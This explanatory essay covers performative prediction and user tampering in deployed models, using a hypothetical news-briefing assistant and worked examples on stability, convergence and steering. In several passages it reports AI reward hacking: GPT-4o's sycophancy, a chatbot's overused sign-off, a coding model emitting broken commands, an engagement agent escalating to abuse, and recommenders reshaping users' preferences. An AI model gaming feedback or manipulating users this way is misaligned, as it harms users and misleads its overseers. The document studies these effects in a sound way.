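# Performative prediction and user tampering as theories of feedback loops in deployed AI models

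## How a deployed model shapes the feedback it later receives

A machine-learning model that many people use can change the data its developers later use to judge and retrain it. In the usual example, a traffic app reports that a road is clear, so drivers take that road and the report stops being true. Video recommendations can instead make a prediction come true, because people watch what the platform displays most prominently, which is what its model predicted they would watch. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy, so statistics alone could never make such forecasts work.

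Performative prediction, a field that Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, studies models that change the data they later receive, especially what happens when developers keep retraining on that data. The theory of user tampering is narrower. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term for recommenders that raise their long-run engagement by changing what users think and like. Both theories were developed for conventional predictors and recommenders, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) counts chatbots and AI assistants among the systems whose outputs people react to in ways that change later data.

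Whether a prediction comes true is a poor guide to whether its influence was good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital models. The first predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Staff follow up with those patients and some of them stay well, so the forecast is wrong but the outcome is better. The second predicts which patients will die. Doctors who trust a high score may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted, which makes the second model appear more accurate than the first.

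### The briefing assistant and its three loops

A hypothetical briefing assistant uses a language model to write each subscriber a news briefing every morning. The subscriber rates the briefing from one to five. The assistant reads the rating and writes a few lines of notes ("more on housing, less sport"), which go into the model's input the next day. At the end of each month, the developer retrains the model on all subscribers' ratings.

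Real products have come close to this kind of feedback loop. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a feature that drew on a user's memory, chat history and direct feedback each night, then delivered updates the next day that the user could rate thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, adds that OpenAI would also use conversations from the feature to improve the model if the user had left that setting on. OpenAI began retiring Pulse in June 2026 and moved daily briefings to scheduled tasks, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026).

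Three feedback loops run through the invented assistant at once.

| Loop | What changes | Who or what changes it | Pace in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The notes in the model's input | The assistant, after it reads a rating | Daily |
| Weights | The deployed parameters, θ | The developer, by retraining | Monthly |
| User | The user state, u: preferences, beliefs and moods | The subscriber, partly in response to the briefings | No schedule |

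A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, and together they make up θ. Its context is the text it receives when someone uses it, such as instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes. The context loop changes the context but not the weights. Serving one subscriber can be treated as one long task, in which each rating changes the notes, the notes change the next briefing, and that briefing receives the next rating. *Reglos* (2026) describes a real assistant of this kind, whose underlying model stays frozen while a nightly pass summarizes the day's sessions and rewrites the user's profile. The loop can also run much faster, as when a coding agent runs its program, reads an error message and tries again.

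Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a misleading explanation inside one conversation may damage one answer, whereas a misleading instruction in stored text keeps affecting later answers. People can read stored text and restore an earlier version, but they may misjudge its effect, because a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour a lot.

The developer runs the feedback loop that changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the developer has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them using one or more reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Cursor, a coding software company, updates its Composer model far more often. *Improving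 Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns users' responses into reward signals and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Retraining on ratings from a few thousand enthusiasts can change what everyone gets, whereas one subscriber's private notes shape only that subscriber's briefings.

No one operates the user loop, in which people's interests shift with what they read and also with their jobs, their friends and events. The developer never observes u directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that the pace of change varies widely, from the hours traffic may take to settle into a new pattern after new route advice to the years loan applicants may take to finish adapting to a bank's model. Many assistants store an estimate of the user, which is easy to confuse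 with the user but can improve while the person stays the same. The evidence behind this estimate is lopsided because, according to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a system receives a rejection after a poor suggestion but gets no sign of whether help was needed when it stays silent, just as the briefing assistant receives no rating for a story it left out.

Because the loops operate at the same time, a rising score is hard to interpret. If a subscriber's average climbs from 3.5 in March to 4.5 in June, the notes may have become more accurate, the June model may write better, or the subscriber may have come to like whatever the assistant produces.

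### Loss, policy and reward

Performative prediction borrows its vocabulary from supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict outcomes from past cases. Suppose the developer wants to predict ratings. The model predicts a 4 for tomorrow's briefing and the subscriber gives it a 2. A *loss* function turns that miss into a number; with squared error the loss is (4 − 2)² = 4. The *data distribution* describes which cases turn up and how often, a case here being a briefing, a subscriber and a rating. The model's *risk* is its average loss over the distribution:

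Risk(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) over cases z from D,

where ℓ is the loss and D the distribution. Ordinary supervised learning looks for the θ with the lowest risk and takes D as fixed. For the briefing assistant D is not fixed, since a different model would write different briefings and so collect different ratings. Performative prediction therefore replaces D with a distribution map D(θ), a function that gives the data the world produces once the developer deploys θ.

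When a deployed model influences the data it is scored on, its developer can lower its loss in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the usual way *learning*, which means fitting the data as they currently are, and the other *steering*, which means moving the data to where the loss is lower. For example, a developer can predict ratings better by finding out what subscribers like or by making subscribers more predictable.

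The assistant also acts, and the theory of user tampering takes its terms for action from reinforcement learning. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward* is the number that comes back, here the rating. A *Markov decision process* puts these into a sequence of steps, on the assumption that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken in it. Kasirzadeh and Evans spell out its five parts for a media recommender:

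- The states record how recent recommendations fared, for instance a user's clicks by topic over the last hour, six hours and day.
- The actions are the articles, or bundles of articles, that the system can recommend.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action.
- The reward function turns clicks or likes into numbers.
- The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count.

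A policy's total value is today's reward, plus γ times tomorrow's reward, plus γ² times the reward of the day after, and so on, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a rating of 5 tomorrow is worth 4.5 today, and a 5 ten days from now is worth about 1.7. At γ = 0, training is *myopic*, meaning it credits an action only with its immediate reward.

The same framework can also describe a single task. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a coding session as a Markov decision process whose state is the whole history of programs and test results so far. It then trains the model one step at a time as a *contextual bandit*, a method that assumes present actions do not influence later states. This is a reasonable simplification for code, because a model can repair a bad program at the next attempt. It looks much less safe for a subscriber, because the next morning's briefing cannot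 reset the subscriber's opinions.

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that performative prediction is a special case of this framework. The action is the choice of model to deploy, the environment returns the data distribution D(θ), and the risk serves as the reward. The basic version has no memory, so the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Extensions drop that assumption, and someone modelling long-term subscribers would probably want to use one.

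### Proxies and what they leave out

The developer of the briefing assistant presumably wants well-informed subscribers. Nobody can measure that every morning, so the system optimizes the rating as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. An inaccurate proxy can be harmless. If every subscriber adds a star out of politeness, the ratings are all too high but still put the briefings in the right order. Errors do harm when they favour particular outputs, because optimization then produces more of those outputs. To detect this, Wahi proposes looking for an average proxy reward that rises from one step to the next while the average reward on the intended task falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect this to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

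User feedback has produced failures like this in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), training that favoured replies likely to attract a "Love" reaction led a chatbot to overuse the sign-off "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most aggressively trained version. A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. A small number of users had tried the new version in trials and liked it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem and that the user feedback had likely amplified it.

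Jackson and colleagues report that their Composer model at one point emitted broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded such examples without penalizing them. They argue that live feedback exposes these tricks, since real users who are trying to get work done notice them, and each one amounts to a bug report. This seems right for broken commands, but it depends on users still wanting what they wanted before. A user whose preferences have shifted toward the system's output has no reason to complain about it.

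Proxies can also fail without retraining. *In-context reward hacking* happens when a model uses feedback it reads during deployment to raise a proxy, with harmful side effects, while its weights stay unchanged. For example, an agent might run a company's social media account with instructions to increase engagement. It posts, reads the counts of likes and replies, and uses them to draft the next post. More provocative posts draw more replies, so the agent makes its drafts more and more provocative, and after enough rounds the account is abusing people. Wang and colleagues list this escalation among the ways agents exploit feedback loops. Chen and colleagues attribute in-context reward hacking in general to repeated self-improvement on vague or noisy feedback.

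### Does the loop settle, and does changing the user pay?

Performative prediction is mainly about whether the loop settles, meaning that after enough rounds, retraining returns the model already in use. Researchers call such a model *performatively stable*. The theory of user tampering is about whether some policy earns more reward by changing the user than by serving them as they are. Whether a loop settles is not enough to determine whether it is healthy.

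In an example with invented figures, the briefing assistant has two styles, calm and alarming. A new subscriber rates calm briefings 4 and alarming ones 3. Ten days of alarming briefings change the subscriber, who from then on rates alarming briefings 5 and calm ones 2. To get ratings of both styles, the developer occasionally sends a briefing in the style the subscriber doesn't usually get, but too rarely to change anyone.

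Whether the first version of the assistant is calm or alarming, the month's ratings favour its tone and retraining keeps it, so the loop settles at a stable point. If that tone is alarming, the data look as if they came from a satisfied user, although the briefings themselves created the taste for alarm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces contain no evidence against it.

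In that example, the alarming style arose by accident and retraining only preserved it. Whether a system would gain by causing the change in the subscriber depends on γ. Permanently calm briefings have a discounted total rating of 4/(1 − γ). Ten days at 3 followed by a permanent 5 give (3 + 2γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ), which is larger when γ¹⁰ exceeds one half, or γ exceeds about 0.933. So if training finds the best policy, a developer who sets γ at 0.9 gets a calm assistant, while one who sets it at 0.95 gets an assistant that receives lower ratings for ten days but changes the subscriber so that later ratings are higher. This loop also stabilizes once the subscriber has changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans found a similar policy in a simulated news recommender.

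Suppose the briefing now forecasts how many cars will use the coast road, and each month's retraining sets the forecast to the count that the last forecast produced. Readers avoid the road when the forecast is high, and the count equals 1,100 minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 400 brings 620 cars, a forecast of 620 brings 356, and a forecast of 356 brings about 673. Each error is a fifth larger than the one before, until the number of drivers limits the swings. Hardt analyses the general rule, in which the next prediction equals a part that the model does not influence plus β times the current prediction. Without further safeguards, retraining converges only if β lies between −1 and 1, and here it is −1.2. If readers responded less strongly, with β at −0.5, each error would be half the size of the one before.

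The drivers' preferences have not changed. They still want a quick way to work, as they did before they read the forecast. A forecast of 500 would have come true, but plain retraining that starts from any other forecast moves further away from 500.

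## Stable and optimal models when predictions change outcomes

Social scientists asked whether a forecast could still come true once people had read it, long before anyone asked how a machine could find such a forecast. Morgenstern was pessimistic in 1928. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a solvent bank that collapses because depositors believe a rumour of its collapse, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, used a theorem from topology to argue that a correct public forecast can exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a pencil. If forecasts and outcomes both run from 0 to 1, the outcome can be plotted against the forecast that causes it as a curve inside a square. A pencil that draws this curve from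 the left edge to the right without leaving the paper must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. To find that point, a forecaster has to know how people respond, including how far they believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls such requirements stringent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, argued that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

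### The distribution map and two standards for a model

The original *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. It replaced the single public forecast with a model that makes a separate forecast for each person from that person's features. It also replaced the pencil curve with the distribution map D(θ), which covers features as well as outcomes. A bank's model can change both. Applicants may close a credit line to look safer, which alters a feature, and a high interest rate based on a forecast of default may push a borrower into default, which alters the outcome.

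The map does not specify how deploying a model changes the data. The developer generally does not know the map and can observe D(θ) only by deploying θ and collecting data.

A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters appear twice, once as the model under test and once as a cause of the test data. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other available model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no alternative φ does better on the data that the deployed model has produced:

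Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ)) for every φ.

A deployed model is stable if no alternative has lower risk on the data the deployed model produces. A developer can test this with the data in hand, by retraining and checking whether the result beats the current model. Testing for optimality would require knowing each alternative φ's risk on the data that φ itself would produce, Risk(φ, D(φ)), which the developer cannot see without deploying φ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality has no equivalent test, because data from one deployment do not in general reveal how another model would perform after its own.

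### A worked example with a yes-or-no outcome

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which is easier to follow with a story attached. Suppose the briefing assistant forecasts whether each subscriber will open today's housing story. The feature x is +1 for subscribers who opened the last one and −1 for those who did not. The assistant places the story higher when its forecast is high, so the forecast partly fulfils itself:

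probability of opening = 1/2 + μx + εθx

forecast = 1/2 + θx

Here μ is the effect of past habits, ε is the strength of the forecast's influence, and θ is the model's only parameter. The loss is the squared error. Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.25. If θ is 0, the assistant forecasts a 50% chance that each person will open the story, but 70% of past readers and 30% of the others open it.

To find the stable model, consider what retraining does. On the data that θ produces, the forecast with the lowest squared error is the true probability, so retraining sets the new parameter to μ + εθ. This returns θ itself when θ = μ + εθ, which gives

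stable θ = μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.27.

A developer who starts from 0 gets 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and so on towards that value.

The optimal model takes a little more algebra. The expected squared error of a forecast of a yes-or-no event has two parts, the variance of the event and the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. In this example the variance is 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² and the squared gap is (μ + εθ − θ)². The sum simplifies to

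PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and as long as ε is below one half, this is lowest at

optimal θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.40.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Forecast for past readers | 77% | 90% |
| Past readers who open the story | 77% | 80% |
| Variance of the outcome | 0.179 | 0.160 |
| Squared gap between forecast and truth | 0 | 0.010 |
| Performative risk | 0.179 | 0.170 |

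The optimal model's forecasts are off by ten percentage points for everyone. It forecasts 90% for past readers, of whom 80% open the story, and 10% for the others, of whom 20% do. Exaggerating lowers the model's loss because it pushes past readers closer to always opening the story and the others closer to never opening it, which makes both groups easier to predict. The variance falls by 0.019, which more than offsets the 0.010 that miscalibration adds to the loss.

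We can calculate Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split between learning and steering for this example. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.197, which is 0.018 higher than the stable model's, so it is worse in terms of learning. Deploying the optimal model changes the data, and this steering lowers its loss by 0.027.

Ordinary retraining would move the model away from the optimum. A developer who deployed θ = 0.40 would see that forecasts of 90% come true only 80% of the time, and would correct θ to 0.30. On that month's data, the correction appears to lower the risk from 0.170 to 0.160. Once deployed, however, the corrected model has a performative risk of 0.175, and further retraining takes it back to the stable point, where the performative risk is 0.179.

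The exaggeration extends beyond this example. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study proper scoring rules, such as squared error and the log loss used to train language models. These rules reward honest probabilities most when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The researchers prove that when forecasts do affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast almost never equals the probability it brings about, under fairly mild conditions. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. If the influence of a yes-or-no forecast has a known limit, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but no rule achieves this for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found that proper rules can reward experts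 for manipulating the world, and built a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with yes-or-no outcomes and audits.

A comment under the online post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that human overconfidence may have a similar cause. If confidence helps people succeed, the most beneficial level of confidence is more extreme than the accurate one.

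### When retraining converges

In the housing example, retraining reached the stable model from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens whenever three premises hold. Here β and γ follow their notation and are unrelated to the slope β and the discount factor γ of the previous section.

- The loss is *strongly convex* in the model's parameters. Plotted against the parameters, it forms a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere, so there is one best model for any given data, and the loss rises steadily with distance from it.
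- The loss is *smooth* in the data. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss, meaning its slope with respect to the parameters, by at most β.
- The distribution map is *Lipschitz*. Changing the deployed parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, the *sensitivity*. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.

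If ε is smaller than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting model. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′, a distance d apart. G(θ) is the model that results from retraining on data collected while θ is deployed.

1. By the third premise, the two models' data distributions are at most εd apart.
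2. By smoothness, the average gradient at any given candidate model therefore differs by at most βεd between the two distributions.
3. The model G(θ′) sits at the bottom of the bowl for the data of θ′, where the gradient is zero. On the data of θ, the gradient at that same model is then at most βεd.
4. By strong convexity, the gradient on the data of θ grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom of its own bowl, which is G(θ). So G(θ′) is at most βεd/γ away from G(θ).

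One round of retraining takes two models a distance d apart to models at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When that factor is below one, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one model that retraining leaves unchanged, which is the stable model. The shift in the data moves the retrained models apart, strong convexity limits how far, and the condition on ε ensures that they end up closer together than the original two.

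In the housing example, only the outcomes change and β and γ are both 2, so the factor equals ε, which is 0.25. Four rounds shrink the distance to the stable model more than two hundredfold. With a factor of 0.9, the guarantee is much weaker in practice, because shrinking the distance a hundredfold takes 44 rounds, or almost four years for a developer who retrains monthly.

The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution and finds the exact best model for it every time. Perdomo and colleagues relax both assumptions. A single gradient step per round is enough if the model's influence is weaker still. With a finite sample, retraining gets close to the stable model and stays there if ε is below γ/(2β), although the sample size in their bound grows exponentially with the number of measurements per case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that releasing the model after every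 small update works well when its influence is weak, and that when the influence is stronger, making many updates between releases converges faster but needs more data.

### How retraining fails without the premises

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each premise. In all of them, the model is a single number θ, and the outcome y responds to θ without noise.

| What is missing | Loss | Response | What retraining does |
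|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 | y = εθ | Jumps between −1 and 1 forever |
| Smoothness | A loss with a sharp kink, plus a strongly convex term | y = εθ | Jumps between 2 and −1/(2ε) forever |
| A sensitivity below γ/β | (y − θ)² | y = 1 + εθ, with ε at 1 or more | Runs off towards infinity, unless it starts at a stable point |
| Any limit on sensitivity | (y − θ)² | y = 1 if θ is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | Alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists |

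The first row is the most surprising because it works for any positive ε. A linear loss has no minimum inside the range, so the best model always lies at one end. A slightly positive y sends θ to −1, which makes y slightly negative and sends θ back to 1. In ordinary supervised learning, a convex loss is enough to find a model with the lowest risk, and strong convexity only speeds up the search. With feedback, strong convexity can determine whether the search ends. This matters for neural networks, including language models, because their losses are generally not convex in their weights.

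For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues propose adding a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a fixed reference model. This makes the loss strongly convex, and in the case shown in the first row, retraining converges if the penalty's curvature is above εβ. The resulting model is stable for the penalized loss instead of the original one. For sensitivities below one, however, the developer can choose a penalty that keeps the model's performative risk close to the optimum when ε is small.

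These counterexamples are worst cases, so a loop that violates a premise may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues also used 18,357 real credit records to simulate loan applicants who adjusted three of their ten features in response to the bank's model. The theorem's condition for full retraining held only at ε = 0.01. In a smaller version with two features, retraining settled near the optimum when ε was small and oscillated when it was large.

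When outcomes respond strongly to predictions, there can also be several stable models. Oesterheld and colleagues give a modern version of Merton's bank, in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve they chose, the forecast matches the actual probability of a run at 10%, 60% and 90%. If each new forecast equals the frequency of runs that the last one produced, forecasts that start below 60% move to 10%, and those that start above 60% move to 90%. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank probably survives.

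The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the outcomes of a representative set of cases, but the model's predictions often determine which outcomes the developer sees. A bank, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee of convergence. They assume that the developer can put a confidence interval around the probability of a positive outcome, and propose retraining against the worst case within that interval. The resulting model stays within a bounded distance of the true stable model.

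### How bad a stable model can be

Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far apart stable and optimal models can lie. Suppose that moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L. Then the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

2Lε/γ.

Let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least (γ/2)d², because the loss is strongly convex. Only the change in data that comes from deploying the optimal model can offset this difference, and that change lowers its loss by at most Lεd. So (γ/2)d² is at most Lεd, which means d is at most 2Lε/γ.

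The bound guarantees that the stable and optimal models are close when predictions have little influence on outcomes, but it can be loose. In the housing example, where θ ranges from 0 to 1, it allows a distance of 0.5, while the actual distance is 0.13. It also limits only the distance between parameters, and models a modest distance apart can still differ greatly in risk.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. The loss is −βzθ + (γ/2)θ², where z is the data, and deploying θ produces z = εθ. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −10 and 10, all three premises hold. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each time, so a model that starts at 8 moves to 6, then 4.5, and converges to the only stable model, θ = 0. The performative risk is −θ²/4, so it rises from −16 to −9 to about −5 over these steps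 and reaches its maximum of 0 at the stable model. The best models, at −10 and 10, have a risk of −25.

Each round of retraining looks like progress to the developer. On the data that θ = 8 produces, moving to θ = 6 lowers the loss from −16 to −18. But when the developer deploys the new model, the data shift and the loss rises to −9. The distance bound is too loose to help, since it allows a gap of 15 between the stable and optimal models when no available model is more than 10 from zero. Widening the range of θ can make the stable model's loss exceed the optimal model's by any amount.

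Retraining converges whenever the sensitivity ε is below γ/β. Miller and colleagues prove that performative risk is sure to be convex, with no misleading peaks or valleys, only up to half that limit, γ/(2β), and only under an extra condition on how the data change between one model and another. Between the two thresholds, retraining can reliably settle on the worst model. The housing example has the same convexity threshold, because the term (1 − 2ε)θ² in its performative risk changes sign when ε passes one half.

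Miller and colleagues conclude that developers should anticipate a model's effect instead of retraining until nothing changes. For some kinds of response, they propose estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the model with the lowest performative risk under that estimate. This makes sense if the loss captures everything the developer ought to care about. If the loss only measures forecasting error, following the procedure means deliberately steering people. In the case of the housing story, it would drive past readers and non-readers further apart because that makes them easier to forecast.

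### Calibrated forecasts can still steer

A developer who distrusts the optimum might aim for *calibrated* forecasts instead, meaning that events with a forecast of 70%, for example, happen about 70% of the time. *Multicalibration* requires this within each of many groups of cases. Formally, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero for every test function c in a chosen collection, where x is the input, p the forecast and y the outcome. When forecasts influence outcomes, the average is over the data that results from using those forecasts.

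Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, connects this requirement to stability. The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and forecasts that change outcomes but not features. For any set of rival models h, if a forecaster passes the tests p − 1/2 and h(x) − 1/2 for every rival, each within a tolerance τ, then no rival's half squared error on the current data is more than 2τ below the forecaster's. The forecaster is therefore stable against those rivals, up to that margin.

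The proof uses an imaginary world in which each outcome is a coin flip with exactly the forecast probability. If the forecaster passes the first test, its loss in the real data is within τ of its loss in the imaginary world. If it passes the other tests, the same is true of each rival's loss. The forecasts are the true probabilities in the imaginary world, so no rival can have a lower expected squared error there. The forecaster's loss in the real data is therefore at most 2τ higher than any rival's.

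Existing online algorithms can find such forecasters in practice. They choose each forecast to offset past errors on similar cases, and they work even if an adversary picks the outcomes, so it does not matter how people react. The finished forecaster picks at random among the rules the algorithm used, and its error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Perdomo therefore needs no limit on sensitivity, which helps in schools where counsellors give extra attention to every student whose forecast falls below a fixed cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) and Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) develop further routes to stability, the second with very few deployments.

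A forecaster can pass these tests with very poor forecasts. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so people follow the forecast almost completely. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster that switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, and it can pass every continuous test to any desired accuracy. Its squared error is 0.25, about the highest any forecast could have. A forecast of 0% would have made the event happen 1% of the time, with an error of 0.01, and a forecast of 100% would have made it happen 99% of the time, with the same error.

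The calibrated forecaster's prediction made the event as likely as a fair coin flip, and a different forecast would have made it nearly certain or nearly impossible. An observer who saw only the forecaster's data would conclude that the event had always been a coin flip and that the forecaster had described it correctly. Perdomo remarks that the data make it seem as if the forecaster had no influence. Merton saw the same problem in the bank rumour, since whoever started it could cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the start.

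The stable model in the housing example has this property too. It forecasts 77% for past readers, and 77% of them open the story, but the developer can't tell from the month's data that only 70% would have opened it under a flat forecast of 50%. To measure the forecast's influence, the developer would have to give some randomly chosen subscribers the placement that goes with a 50% forecast, whatever their history, and compare how often they open the story.

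## Retraining when the model's influence is strong

The convergence theorem for repeated retraining requires the model's influence on the data to be smooth, and weak enough that the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below one. Farina and Perdomo think these conditions clearly fail in many practical settings.

### Decisions at a cut-off

A model's influence is often not smooth when people act on a cut-off, as the school counsellors in the previous section did. Physicians do the same when they treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites a study of Wisconsin public schools as evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at such a cut-off.

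Suppose a group of students have identical records, so the model forecasts the same chance of graduating for all of them. Counsellors help them if the forecast is 70% or lower, and 80% of them graduate with help and 60% without it. If the model forecasts 60%, the counsellors help and 80% graduate. The school retrains the model on that year's data, and the new forecast is 80%, so the counsellors don't help and 60% graduate. No forecast is stable, because any forecast up to 70% leads to a graduation rate of 80%, and any higher forecast leads to a rate of 60%.

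When people act on a threshold, whether the distribution map is continuous depends on how their scores are distributed. Farina and Perdomo write that it is always discontinuous, which is slightly too strong. If students' scores are spread out, a small change in the parameters takes only a few students across the cut-off, and the data for the whole school shift only a little. The map jumps when many people share a score, as they do when a model uses only a handful of yes-or-no features. When scores are close together near the cut-off but not identical, the map is smooth but steep, so ρ may still be far above one.

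### Hardt's stable signal

In July 2026, Hardt showed that retraining can settle however strong the model's influence is, if outcomes also depend on something the model cannot affect. He assumes that when the developer deploys a forecast f, the average outcome for a case x is

average outcome = a f\*(x) + b f(x).

Here f\* is the *stable signal*, a > 0 is its strength, and b is the strength of the feedback. In Hardt's example the outcome is the time a visitor spends watching a video, and f\* might be the video's quality.

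The briefing assistant could forecast reading time in the same way, in minutes above or below the average story. Its developer retrains by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty, λf(x)², that discourages large forecasts. For a single story, let m be the average outcome and c a candidate forecast. The developer minimizes (c − m)² + λc², whose slope is zero at c = m/(1 + λ). Putting in the formula for m gives the update

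f_next = (a f\* + b f)/(1 + λ).

Retraining leaves f unchanged when f = a f\*/(1 + λ − b). Subtracting this fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the difference between f and the fixed point by b/(1 + λ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point exactly when |b| is below 1 + λ. This still holds if the deployed model changes how often each story appears, because the developer's best forecast for one story does not depend on the others. But every story has to keep appearing, because the briefing assistant gets no reading time for a story it leaves out.

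Let a = 0.2, b = 1.5 and λ = 1. The fixed point is 0.2/(2 − 1.5) = 0.4 times f\*, and the error shrinks by a quarter each round. Suppose a housing story has a signal of 1 and a sport story 0.5, but the first model favours sport.

| Round | Housing, λ = 1 | Sport, λ = 1 | Housing, λ = 0 | Sport, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
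| 7 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 6.43 | 20.30 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.20 | none | none |

Housing overtakes sport in the seventh round if the penalty is applied. Without the penalty, both forecasts grow indefinitely, and sport keeps the lead it happened to have in the first model's forecasts.

Without the penalty, there is still a stable point at 0.2/(1 − 1.5) = −0.4 times f\*. At this point, the assistant predicts that readers will spend 0.4 minutes less on the housing story than on the average story, so it places the story low. Readers then spend 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 minutes on it relative to the average, which matches the prediction. The stories with the strongest signal therefore rank last, and the resulting data support that ranking. Retraining moves the model away from this point because any deviation from it grows by half each round.

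Hardt also shows how to find b from two rounds of retraining. The penalized housing forecast rises by 0.1 and then by 0.075, a ratio of 0.75, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + λ gives b = 1.5. The method requires exact data and a response that stays the same from round to round. Once b is known, the developer can convert the penalized fixed point into the stable point of the original loss. If b is below one, the conversion only rescales the forecasts. Here it multiplies them by −1 and reverses their ranking, so a developer who wants to follow the signal should skip it.

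The penalty makes the forecasts too small. At the fixed point, the outcome is always 1 + λ times the forecast, so the housing story gets 0.8 minutes when the model predicts 0.4. That does no harm if the assistant only ranks stories, but it matters for the coast road from the first section, where b is −1.2. A penalty of 0.3 would make that forecast settle at 440 cars, but the actual count would be 572, whereas an unpenalized forecast of 500 would have come true. Raising λ speeds up convergence but shrinks the forecasts further. In the story example, λ = 3 gives a fixed point of 0.08 times f\*.

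When only the ranking matters, the developer can drop the penalty and rescale the whole forecast to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that this recovers the signal's direction for any positive b, unless the first model points exactly the opposite way. Convergence slows as the feedback gets stronger relative to the signal.

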